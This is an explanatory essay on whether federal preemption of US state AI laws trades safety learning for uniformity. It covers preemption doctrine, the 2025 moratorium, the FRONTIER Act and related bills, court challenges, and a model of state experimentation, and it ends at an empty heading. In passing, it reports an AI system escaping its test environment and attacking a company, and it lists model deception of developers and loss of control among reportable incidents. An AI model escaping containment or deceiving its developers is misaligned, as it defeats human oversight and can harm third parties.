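# Does barring local AI rules trade safety learning for uniformity?

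## What preemption is and what the dispute is about

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. In the United States it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and it shapes the rules for drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and most other large industries. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the long-running dispute over it. Supporters of broad preemption point to the benefits of one national rule and to federal agencies' expertise. Opponents value the chance to try different policies and state governments' greater accountability to voters. They also argue that state courts deter harmful conduct and compensate injured people where federal regulators have left gaps.

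Since 2025 the dispute over preemption has extended to artificial intelligence. States and cities have written their own AI rules. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) opens with the example of Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of face recognition in places open to the public. Congress has considered several bills to override such rules, beginning with a ten-year bar that the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and the European Union limits what its member states may add to its AI Act. Critics say these bars give up knowledge about which rules work, and early notice of harm, in exchange for one set of rules across a market. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the bar is drafted.

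### Three ways federal law displaces state law

American courts sort preemption into three kinds: express, field and conflict. The U.S. Supreme Court's sports betting ruling, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), gives an example of each.

In express preemption, Congress says in the statute itself that it overrides state law. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of the carriers, so that states could not reimpose the kind of control it had just lifted.

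Field preemption applies, even without such a clause, when federal rules cover a subject so completely that courts conclude Congress left no room for the states. In a 2012 case against Arizona, for example, the Supreme Court held that states may not regulate the registration of foreign nationals at all, even with a rule that matches the federal one.

Conflict preemption arises when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, federal law forbids generic drug makers to change the label that the Food and Drug Administration approved. One state's injury law in effect required a fuller warning, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the state law was preempted. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has found compliance with both laws impossible even when a company could have avoided the conflict by taking its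 product off the market.

### Floors, ceilings and the clauses around them

A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Federal law on electronic payments and gift cards is a floor because it treats any state law that gives consumers more protection as consistent with it. Federal meat-inspection law is a ceiling because it bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this bar covered California's extra rules for slaughterhouses, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both the state and federal rules.

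Most preemption clauses come with exceptions, and a savings clause lists the state laws that stay in force. The 2025 moratorium had one that favored deregulation. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, states could have kept enforcing laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI. A savings clause does not always protect what it lists. The federal car-safety statute preserves liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. In a 2000 case against Honda, the Supreme Court agreed that the statute's preemption clause did not cover the lawsuit, but blocked it anyway, holding that it conflicted with federal policy.

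A waiver lets one named government keep its own stricter rule. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, it allowed only California to seek a waiver (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025).

The remaining two terms concern time. A moratorium bars lower-level rules for a set period, with or without a central rule in their place. A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The bipartisan House draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would preempt state laws for three years, compared with the ten proposed in 2025. Supporters of the 2025 bar had cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act, whose moratorium on certain state taxes was also initially set at three years. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive,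 and Likely Unconstitutional* accepted three years as a plausible period for learning but called ten "virtually forever in AI time".

### A bar with no federal rule behind it

The sports-betting case set the main constitutional limit on such bars. In the 1990s Congress made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting, but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed part of its own ban in 2014, and the college athletic association and the professional leagues sued. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with New Jersey. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that Congress has no power to issue orders to state governments, a principle lawyers call the anticommandeering rule. Earlier cases had applied the rule to federal commands that states do something. The leagues argued that a command not to legislate was different, but the Court called that distinction "empty".

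The law's defenders also argued that the provision was simply preemption. The Court replied that a provision must meet two conditions to preempt state law. First, it must exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. The Supremacy Clause does not supply that power, since it only determines which law prevails when state and federal law conflict. Second, the provision must be best read as regulating private actors. The betting provision failed the second condition because it could only be read as directed at the states. It gave nobody a federal right to open a betting shop, and a person who opened one would not have violated it, whether or not the state approved.

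A clause's wording alone does not decide whether it is valid. The 1978 airline clause also reads like an order to the states, but the Court treated it as valid because, in substance, it gives carriers a right to do business subject only to federal constraints.

This makes a bar with no federal rule behind it legally awkward. The 2025 moratorium was addressed to states and placed no duty on any AI company. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that it was "not a close case", because the airlines' right was part of a comprehensive federal scheme and nothing comparable governs AI in private markets. If barring states from regulating were enough to create such a right, preempting state law would be no different from commandeering state legislatures.

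Riggs, a law student at Yale, disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*, arguing that Congress can give people a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state law without attaching any duties to it. If Congress repealed the duties that a valid preemptive drug-labeling scheme places on manufacturers, the repeal could hardly turn the remaining preemption clause into a command to the states. Courts also strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, such as an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps, even when Congress has enacted nothing on the subject. Congress can presumably do by statute what the Constitution already does without one. Riggs suggests a safer draft that would make everyone immune from civil liability under any state AI law passed after a given date. Riggs also concedes that historical practice goes against the main argument, and thinks a broad bar without federal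 standards would be bad policy.

Riggs seems to have the better argument on the narrow point. The U.S. Supreme Court's formula covers a federal law that "confers rights" on private actors as well as one that restricts them. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore read somewhat more into the opinion than it says when they take it to require a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Still, the Court described the airlines' right as a right to engage in certain conduct, and a bare immunity from future AI laws gives companies less than that. Riggs answers that the airline clause licenses no particular conduct either, since state laws against prostitution still apply to airlines even though they limit the "services" an airline can sell. The opinion does not settle whether such a limited right is enough for preemption, so any company that relied on a bar of this kind would have to expect a challenge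 to it.

Such a bar would also be historically unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed how Congress handled earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, and found that it has seldom preempted state law without a federal replacement. The replacement can be weak. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred state labelling rules and substituted a far milder federal standard. The finding rests on case histories, not a count of statutes, and the airline law is a borderline case because Congress was reducing federal control while it preempted the states. Pairing preemption with a federal rule also has a practical benefit, Fu and Phillips-Robins argue, because working out the rule helps legislators see which parts of state authority they need to displace. The Senate draft described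 by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, follows this pattern by pairing an override of state AI laws with a federal duty of care for AI companies.

### Comparing rules and noticing harm

When critics say preemption sacrifices "safety learning," they combine two losses, one of which can occur without the other. The first is the loss of policy experimentation, in which jurisdictions try different rules and somebody compares the results. The second is the loss of early warning, in which a complaint, inspection, mandatory report or lawsuit reveals a harm before it becomes widespread. Only experimentation requires rules that differ. If fifty states enforced an identical rule, people could still bring complaints to fifty sets of officials and courts.

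A federal statute can bar differing state safety standards and still allow injury lawsuits, as the law on recreational boats does. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 forbids any state safety standard that is not identical to the federal one, so there are no rival state standards to compare. But the act also provides that obeying the federal rules does not relieve anyone of liability at common law, and in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Supreme Court let injury suits proceed. Lawsuits can therefore still reveal that a boat is dangerous. The decision depended largely on the act's wording. It bars "a law or regulation", which the Court took to mean enacted rules only. The statute on medical devices bars any differing "requirement", and, as Adkins and colleagues explain, the Court ordinarily reads that word to include the duties that injured people sue under. Choosing "requirement"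 can therefore block lawsuits, and the warnings they provide, even if the statute never mentions them.

Officials can serve the same purpose as courts. Congress let states enforce the federal rules on nutrition labels but not change them, so local inspectors still apply a uniform standard.

Preemption can also mainly damage early warning. If Congress barred new state AI laws and left the existing ones alone, researchers could still compare the rules already in force. But if a new kind of harm appeared a year later, no state could pass an AI law requiring companies to report it.

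### The claim in four premises

The claim that a bar on local AI rules trades safety learning for uniformity needs four premises:

1. Differing local rules produce safety learning.
2. A bar on local rules stops that learning.
3. A bar delivers uniformity.
4. No available design gives both.

Opponents of preemption tend to take it as obvious that differing state laws produce knowledge about what works. The Just Security commentators write that state experiments generate "vital empirical data about what works", but they offer this as a general virtue of federalism and do not show it happening. Two states with different laws amount to an experiment only if somebody measures what followed in each and the difference in outcomes comes from the law.

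The second premise looks strongest for a sweeping bar. Hung writes that the 2025 provision "precluded experimentation", which is hard to dispute for statutes aimed at AI. Its effect on general laws against fraud, negligence or discrimination, which also bring harms to light, is less clear. The R Street Institute thought the text left open whether it covered laws that affect AI only incidentally. It suggested that courts might decide this in the states' favour by applying the presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation under which federal law displaces traditional state powers only if Congress clearly meant it to. States could not safely rely on this, because several federal appeals courts have stopped applying the presumption to express preemption clauses since a 2016 Supreme Court decision, according to Adkins and colleagues.

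Supporters of a bar usually assume the third premise, because they mainly want one to end the patchwork (state rules that differ enough to raise the cost of operating nationally). An example from Riggs shows how the premise can be false. In it, California forbids students to use AI to write essays, Congress then freezes new state AI laws, and Montana later tries to pass the same ban. The freeze blocks Montana's law but leaves California's in force, so it keeps the two states' rules different. The bar the House passed in 2025 would avoid this result because it covered enforcement of both old and new laws, but any general laws it spared would still vary from state to state.

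Many people deny the fourth. Just Security's commentators want a federal baseline with room for states to experiment above it. Fu and Phillips-Robins would consider federal rules for developing large models and state rules for many of their uses.

Which side benefits depends on which of these premises fails. If differing rules teach little, or if a bar leaves most of the learning intact, then a bar sacrifices less learning than its critics say. If a bar does not deliver uniformity, the critics have understated their case, because the public would lose the learning without getting a single market in return. If some design preserves most of the learning and delivers most of the uniformity, the question becomes how to draft the clause rather than whether to preempt.

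## What the American proposals would remove and put in place

Proposals for federal preemption have changed a great deal since 2025. The first would have barred almost every state law aimed at AI and put no federal rule in its place. By July 2026, the leading House bill barred state rules on only three subjects and created federal duties for each. In November, members of both parties proposed a federal standard that states could exceed. The proposals differ in which state laws they would bar, what would replace those laws and how long the bar would last.

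### From the moratorium to the executive order

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 had the widest reach. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, it covered state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category is broad enough to include software that screens job applicants. A compromise cut the period from ten years to five before the Senate removed the whole provision.

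Republicans next tried to attach a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but gave up in December 2025. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the party was split, with some Republicans pressing for a compromise that would let states keep passing laws to protect children or prevent fraud.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the order relies on lawsuits and money. To bring the lawsuits, the Attorney General issued a memo on January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), creating a group of government lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. They may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations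 preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The preemption argument is weak as long as so few federal regulations deal with AI.

The order made states ineligible for some federal broadband money if the Commerce Department considers their AI laws onerous. It also has exemptions for state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the legislation that the order asked White House advisers to draft, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

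The White House published its framework for that legislation in March 2026 as recommendations to Congress. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also has a broad draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts among the attempts at a national framework. Neither the White House's recommendations nor Blackburn's draft has become law.

### The June draft: three years, and a federal rule

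In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would leave in place general laws and laws on what happens after a company releases a model. The ban and the draft's requirement of independent audits would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

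The federal duties come largely from state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, records that all three are now law. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft follows them closely but not exactly. Under the draft, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California sets the same deadlines, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so a uniform federal rule would slow reporting in those two states. The draft would also require reports of more kinds of incident, because it counts some failures even when nobody has been hurt.

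The bar also covers many more models than the replacement does. The federal safety duties apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations, but the bar protects the development of "any artificial intelligence model". If a state set rules for training a small model that reads X-rays, the bar would override its law and no federal safety duty would replace it. For models of that size, the draft works much like the 2025 moratorium, with a shorter term. A state could also raise the anticommandeering objection again, although the government could now respond that the clause is part of a real federal scheme.

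### The FRONTIER Act: narrower but permanent

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft over seven weeks and introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, without the three-year limit. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bars states from imposing obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how they handle that risk, and incident reporting. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. States keep their general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on government purchases.

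*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers of federal duties, which rise with the size of the company. Every developer of a model above the 10^26 threshold would report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. Those that also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion in such spending, would hire a federally licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its release, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable.

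This comes much closer to replacing what states would lose, but some gaps remain. States could no longer require developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", and the federal list of reportable incidents omits such failures, although the June draft had included them. The list covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. Large developers must separately report catastrophic risks arising from their models, and those reports would cover some failed safeguards. But a smaller frontier developer might not have to tell anyone about a safeguard that failed without causing harm, even though early warning depends heavily on such near misses.

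The bill also does not define "new" in its central clause, which forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets, but those statutes already exist, and a court could take "new" to mean obligations created after the federal act. The act would then freeze the three state regimes in place and stop other states from trying anything different, much as in Riggs's example of the two states and the student essays. Companies would face federal rules on top of the existing state ones. The word "enforce" suggests the opposite reading, since a ban on enforcement makes most sense if it covers laws already in force. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by specifying the date after which an obligation counts as new.

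Timing is also a problem, because the bar has no delayed start, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue rules on what safety frameworks must contain and how auditors are licensed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (ARI) that the market for auditors "will take years to set up". Even if that forecast is wrong, the states would have to stop before the federal system was working under the bill's own timetable.

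### Lawsuits and state officials under the FRONTIER Act

Injury suits, another source of early warning, look safer under the June draft than under the July bill. The draft included a sentence expressly preserving common-law remedies. The FRONTIER Act drops it and bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" within the three subjects. As the medical-device statute shows, the word "requirement" can block injury suits. But the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Ordinary negligence law fits that description, so most suits would probably go ahead. A claim that a developer should have disclosed its test results on catastrophic risk would be more likely to be blocked. Under the bill, nobody could sue licensed auditors over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

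State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The U.S. Attorney General could intervene, and a federal suit would block or pause a state's suit over the same violation. Many officials would enforce one rule, as with nutrition labels, which would preserve some early warning but not policy experimentation. Outside researchers would see less than officials. They would get a redacted version of the yearly audit, and the licensed auditors' assessments would be exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests.

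### The Senate talks and the November turn toward a floor

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As Stan reported in September 2026, relaying Reuters, the bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could contest the decision in federal court. How much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests remained in dispute. The negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders could not tell which state laws the bill would override or for how long. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the subject before the August recess.

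Pressure to act grew after an OpenAI system got out of its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the act, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. On September 16, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged their leaders to act, in a letter published with *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee in July.

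Two of the other signatories, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, went further on November 19, releasing an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The same day, Trahan proposed revisions that would make the FRONTIER Act's standard a floor too.

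This reverses what the FRONTIER Act had offered companies. Under a floor, a developer that satisfied the federal rule could still have to report to New York within 72 hours. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have so far published only an outline of the bill, and Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the next Congress would have to start again with whichever version its members reintroduce.

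### Five state laws under four proposals

The table shows how the two proposals backed by legislative text, the 2025 moratorium and the SAFE AI outline, would affect five kinds of state law. Most entries are interpretations of the wording, and a court might read it differently. The table omits the executive order because it displaces no law by itself, and it omits the Senate talks because they have produced no text.

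| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers | Barred | Barred for three years | Sponsors mean to bar it; the word "new" leaves doubt | Stands |
| California AB 2013: public summaries of training data | Barred | Barred, according to Trahan's office | Probably stands, since its subject is not catastrophic risk | Stands |
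| Colorado SB 26-189: AI used in important decisions about people | Barred | Rules for businesses using AI stand; any rules for developers before release are doubtful | Probably stands | Stands |
| Minnesota HF 1606: ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people | Barred | Probably stands; doubtful if a company must retrain a model to comply | Stands | Stands |
| A companion-chatbot law requiring warnings and a procedure for suicidal users | Barred | Probably stands; same doubt about retraining | Stands for minors; for adults, a duty to report incidents to the state is doubtful | Stands |

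The moratorium treats all five laws alike, although they address different harms. The two House bills, by contrast, would let states keep experimenting with rules for chatbots or hiring software but would preempt most of their rules on catastrophic risk. States would therefore lose room to experiment mainly on catastrophic risk, where only three have legislated so far.

The entry for chatbots is doubtful because the FRONTIER Act is loosely worded. Its third barred subject is headed "Frontier AI incident reporting", but the text underneath covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic harm. The examples that follow are all severe, so a court might read the general wording as covering only similarly severe incidents. If it did not, a state could lose the power to make chatbot companies report suicide attempts by adult users.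 ARI raises a similar worry about laws that protect patients and consumers.

The narrower bill might also bar mild state rules while leaving room for harsh ones. Its preemption clause covers only disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Read literally, the clause would stop a state from asking for a developer's test results but not from flatly prohibiting the release of a model with certain dangerous abilities. A company would surely argue that such a prohibition conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, and it might win, but it would have to rely on conflict preemption rather than the clause.

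### Where development ends and deployment begins

Most doubts about the June draft come from its attempt to divide state power by stage. The draft defines "development" as what a developer does to a model before making it available, including setting training goals, training it, and testing whether it is safe to release. States may regulate whatever happens at release or later.

That line is hard to apply to AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of their training data. Training is plainly development, but having to publish a notice when a system goes on offer looks like a condition on offering it. Trahan's office told reporters that the draft would preempt the law, along with part of California's SB 942 on watermarking, according to Roll Call. Accounts conflict on Illinois's SB 315. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*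 that the draft would not override it, but Trahan's office had listed Illinois's law among those the draft would "federalize".

Chatbot laws raise a similar problem. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public should be safe from preemption, but one that requires changes to how they train or test a model before release may not be. Many laws do both. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, the law regulates the product, but the company may have to retrain its model to comply. Retraining counts as development even if the original model came out a year earlier, because the draft treats anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of a new one.

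In court, the state would argue that a law that never mentions training does not "specifically" regulate it, whatever companies must do to comply. The company could cite the 2012 slaughterhouse case. California had banned both the slaughter and the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the sales ban separately, because any state could then control slaughterhouses by regulating what they sell. The state probably has the stronger argument here, since the draft expressly protects laws on "distribution" and "offering" and the federal meat statute had no such exception. Still, companies and states could spend much of the three years litigating the question.

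The July bill mostly avoids this problem because it bars rules by subject, so a duty unrelated to the three barred subjects is not barred, no matter when it applies. The old distinction remains in one exception, which lets states regulate the users of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers about "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A court might wrongly read that condition as a second, broader bar.

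### The route through the courts

Without a statute, the administration has turned to litigation, so far in support of a company's lawsuit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in spring 2026 to block Colorado's first AI law, which required disclosures about algorithms used in matters such as mortgages and hiring. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. In its complaint, the department challenged an exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said that states should not make models "alter truthful output". Colorado has since replaced the law with SB 26-189. Because the legislature made the change, it set no precedent for other states.

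xAI's second suit has gone badly so far. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation and took effect on August 1, 2026. The company sued on July 27, arguing that the ban restricts speech in violation of the First Amendment. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page from AI Challenge Watch, records what followed. On July 31 the court refused an emergency order, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing and asked only three days before it took effect. On September 4 it refused a preliminary injunction, citing the same delay and the absence of irreparable harm. It did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. The company appealed the same day. The Justice Department has made a filing in this case too, but the tracker classes it as a private challenge.

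Neither suit has shown that the courts will produce a single national rule. A judgment against a state usually removes one law, or one clause of it, and other states can still try different wording. The First Amendment argument could also work against a national standard. The amendment binds Congress as well as Minnesota, so if xAI won on that ground, a federal ban with the same wording would be vulnerable too.

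### What supporters and opponents say

The administration's case rests on cost and competition. In the order, it complains of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which it considers especially hard on start-ups. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a more limited argument. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". That patchwork is hypothetical for frontier safety, since only three states have such laws and they share a basic design. Concern for start-ups is not a strong reason here either. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill because it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

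Obernolte and Trahan also argue, in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". That is a good reason for a federal rule, since a state without a frontier AI law cannot protect its residents from a model built elsewhere. But it is not a reason to bar other states from asking for more, because a federal minimum would address the cross-border problem just as well. The case for a federal maximum has to rest on the cost of differing rules, or on the chance that one state's rule does harm beyond its borders.

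Opponents make this distinction. According to Roll Call, Brad Carson, ARI's president, said that the June draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a "federal ceiling". He argued that over the past two decades states had acted on technology while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk, but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That complaint has some force, because the draft would bar state laws about all models but place duties on only a few large developers.

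The disagreement over preemption crosses party lines. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the moratorium. The industry is also divided. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt and that Congress should pass a national transparency standard. Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund, made Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, its prime target in the 2026 congressional elections.

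The July bill's narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation. Trahan's office reported the endorsement in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had called the June version the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but thought it "should not be passed" without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill went some way toward both. ARI still objected that the new bar on state rules had no end date. The sponsors had narrowed what it covered but dropped the clause that would have forced Congress to reconsider it.

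## How differing rules produce knowledge, and when they fail to

People who claim that differing state laws produce knowledge usually quote Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required anyone who made and sold ice to hold a state license, and a licensed company sued to stop a competitor from operating in Oklahoma City without one. The Supreme Court sided with the competitor, holding that a state cannot excuse an infringement of constitutional liberty by calling the law an experiment. Brandeis wrote in dissent that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country" (quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*).

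Brandeis was defending a state's right to act, not showing that other states would benefit. Callander and Harstad point out in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013) that a trial that carries no risk for the rest of the country may also bring it no benefit. They also ask why learning should require a federation, since governments can watch foreign countries too. If state AI laws were barred, Congress could still study how the European Union's rules work out. But Europe differs from the United States in so many ways that this comparison is harder to interpret than one between Ohio and Indiana.

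### What makes two laws an experiment

An experiment needs a comparison group as well as different laws and measured outcomes. One state's outcomes must approximate what would have happened in the other without its law, so the two states must be fairly alike or researchers must be able to adjust for their differences. The knowledge is worth little until some government acts on it by copying the better rule or dropping the worse one.

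AI products may not meet these conditions. Suppose one state requires chatbot companies to direct suicidal users to a crisis line and the state next door does not. Researchers could compare self-harm among users in the two states before and after the law. But if the company finds it cheaper to change the chatbot for everybody, users next door get the crisis line too and no longer serve as a comparison group. The law could then do a great deal of good without creating any difference between the two states' figures. Laws on how businesses use AI, for example in screening job applicants, allow a cleaner comparison because employers in different states can behave differently.

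Catastrophic risk is even harder to study by comparing states, because incidents on the scale the FRONTIER Act covers would be rare. If neither California nor Texas has one in five years, nobody can conclude that California's law helped. Researchers would need a substitute measure, such as near misses, but a state that requires reports will record more of them than a state that does not. So the House bills would take the most authority from states in the area where comparing them reveals the least about outcomes. State trials could still show what a reporting rule costs and whether officials find the reports useful.

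### What ten years of trials are worth

Suppose legislators have many candidate rules and cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Compared with having no rule, each is equally likely to be worth +10 or −4 a year to the whole country, and trying it for one year reveals which. Suppose also that we count benefits over ten years without discounting, and that a rule that works in one state works equally well in the others.

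A national rule that nobody can revise is worth 3 a year on average, or 30 over the decade. If Congress can change the rule every year, it keeps a good one and replaces a bad one with a new candidate. Let V(n) be the expected value of starting an untested rule with n years left. Half the time the rule is good and stays in force for all n years. Half the time it costs 4 in its first year, and Congress starts again with n − 1 years left:

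V(n) = ½ × 10n + ½ × (−4 + V(n − 1)), where V(0) = 0

This gives V(1) = 3, V(2) = 9.5, V(3) = 17.75 and eventually V(10) = 86.0. If Congress can act only every three years, a bad rule costs 12 before anyone can remove it:

W(n) = ½ × 10n + ½ × (−12 + W(n − 3)), where W(1) = 3

Here W(4) = 15.5, W(7) = 36.75 and W(10) = 62.4.

Now let four states of equal size each test a different rule. The country still averages 3 in the first year. There is only a 1 in 16 chance that all four rules are bad. Otherwise every state adopts a good one and the country collects 10 a year from then on:

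U(n) = 3 + 15/16 × 10(n − 1) + 1/16 × U(n − 1), where U(0) = 0

U(10) comes to 92.5, less whatever it costs companies to operate under four rules.

| Arrangement | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| One national rule, never revised | 30.0 |
| One national rule, revisable every three years | 62.4 |
| One national rule, revisable every year | 86.0 |
| Four states that all use the same rule, revisable every year | 86.0 |
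| Four states with different rules, each revising its own and ignoring the others | 86.0 |
| Four states testing two different rules and copying the better one | 90.7, less the cost of fragmentation |
| Four states testing four different rules and copying the best one | 92.5, less the cost of fragmentation |

State trials add only 6.5 over the decade compared with a national rule that Congress can change every year, but 62.5 compared with one that never changes. Losses from a patchwork of state rules would cancel the smaller gain if they exceeded 6.5. The loss from preemption therefore depends mostly on how easy the national rule is to revise, and then on how much the state rules differ. Differences that no one copies add nothing. Two different rules provide most of the benefit of four, so the country can learn from state laws without having fifty versions.

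Congress rarely revises a statute every year. The FRONTIER Act would partly avoid this problem by leaving some details to the Commerce Department, which can amend its rules without a new act of Congress. But only Congress could lift the bar on state rules. The three state frontier AI laws are so alike that, for now, they are more like one rule than several.

The result also depends on how quickly a trial reveals a rule's worth. If a trial took three years instead of one, a single national rule would be worth 62 no matter how often Congress was willing to change it, while four different state rules would be worth 78. Slow results make simultaneous trials more valuable because a country with one rule must wait three years to discover each mistake. The effects of a single national rule may well also take longer to detect, because there is no comparison group.

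Even if most AI rules do harm, this arithmetic favors a bar only if governments keep the bad ones. Suppose one candidate rule in four is good. A permanent national rule would then lose 5 over the decade, so having no rule would be better. But a national rule that Congress could replace or repeal every year would be worth about 60, and four different state rules about 85. The rarer good rules are, the more it helps to test several at once, provided states promptly repeal the failures. A ten-year bar without a national rule, like the 2025 moratorium, is worth zero in both versions of the arithmetic.

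### Why states may try too little

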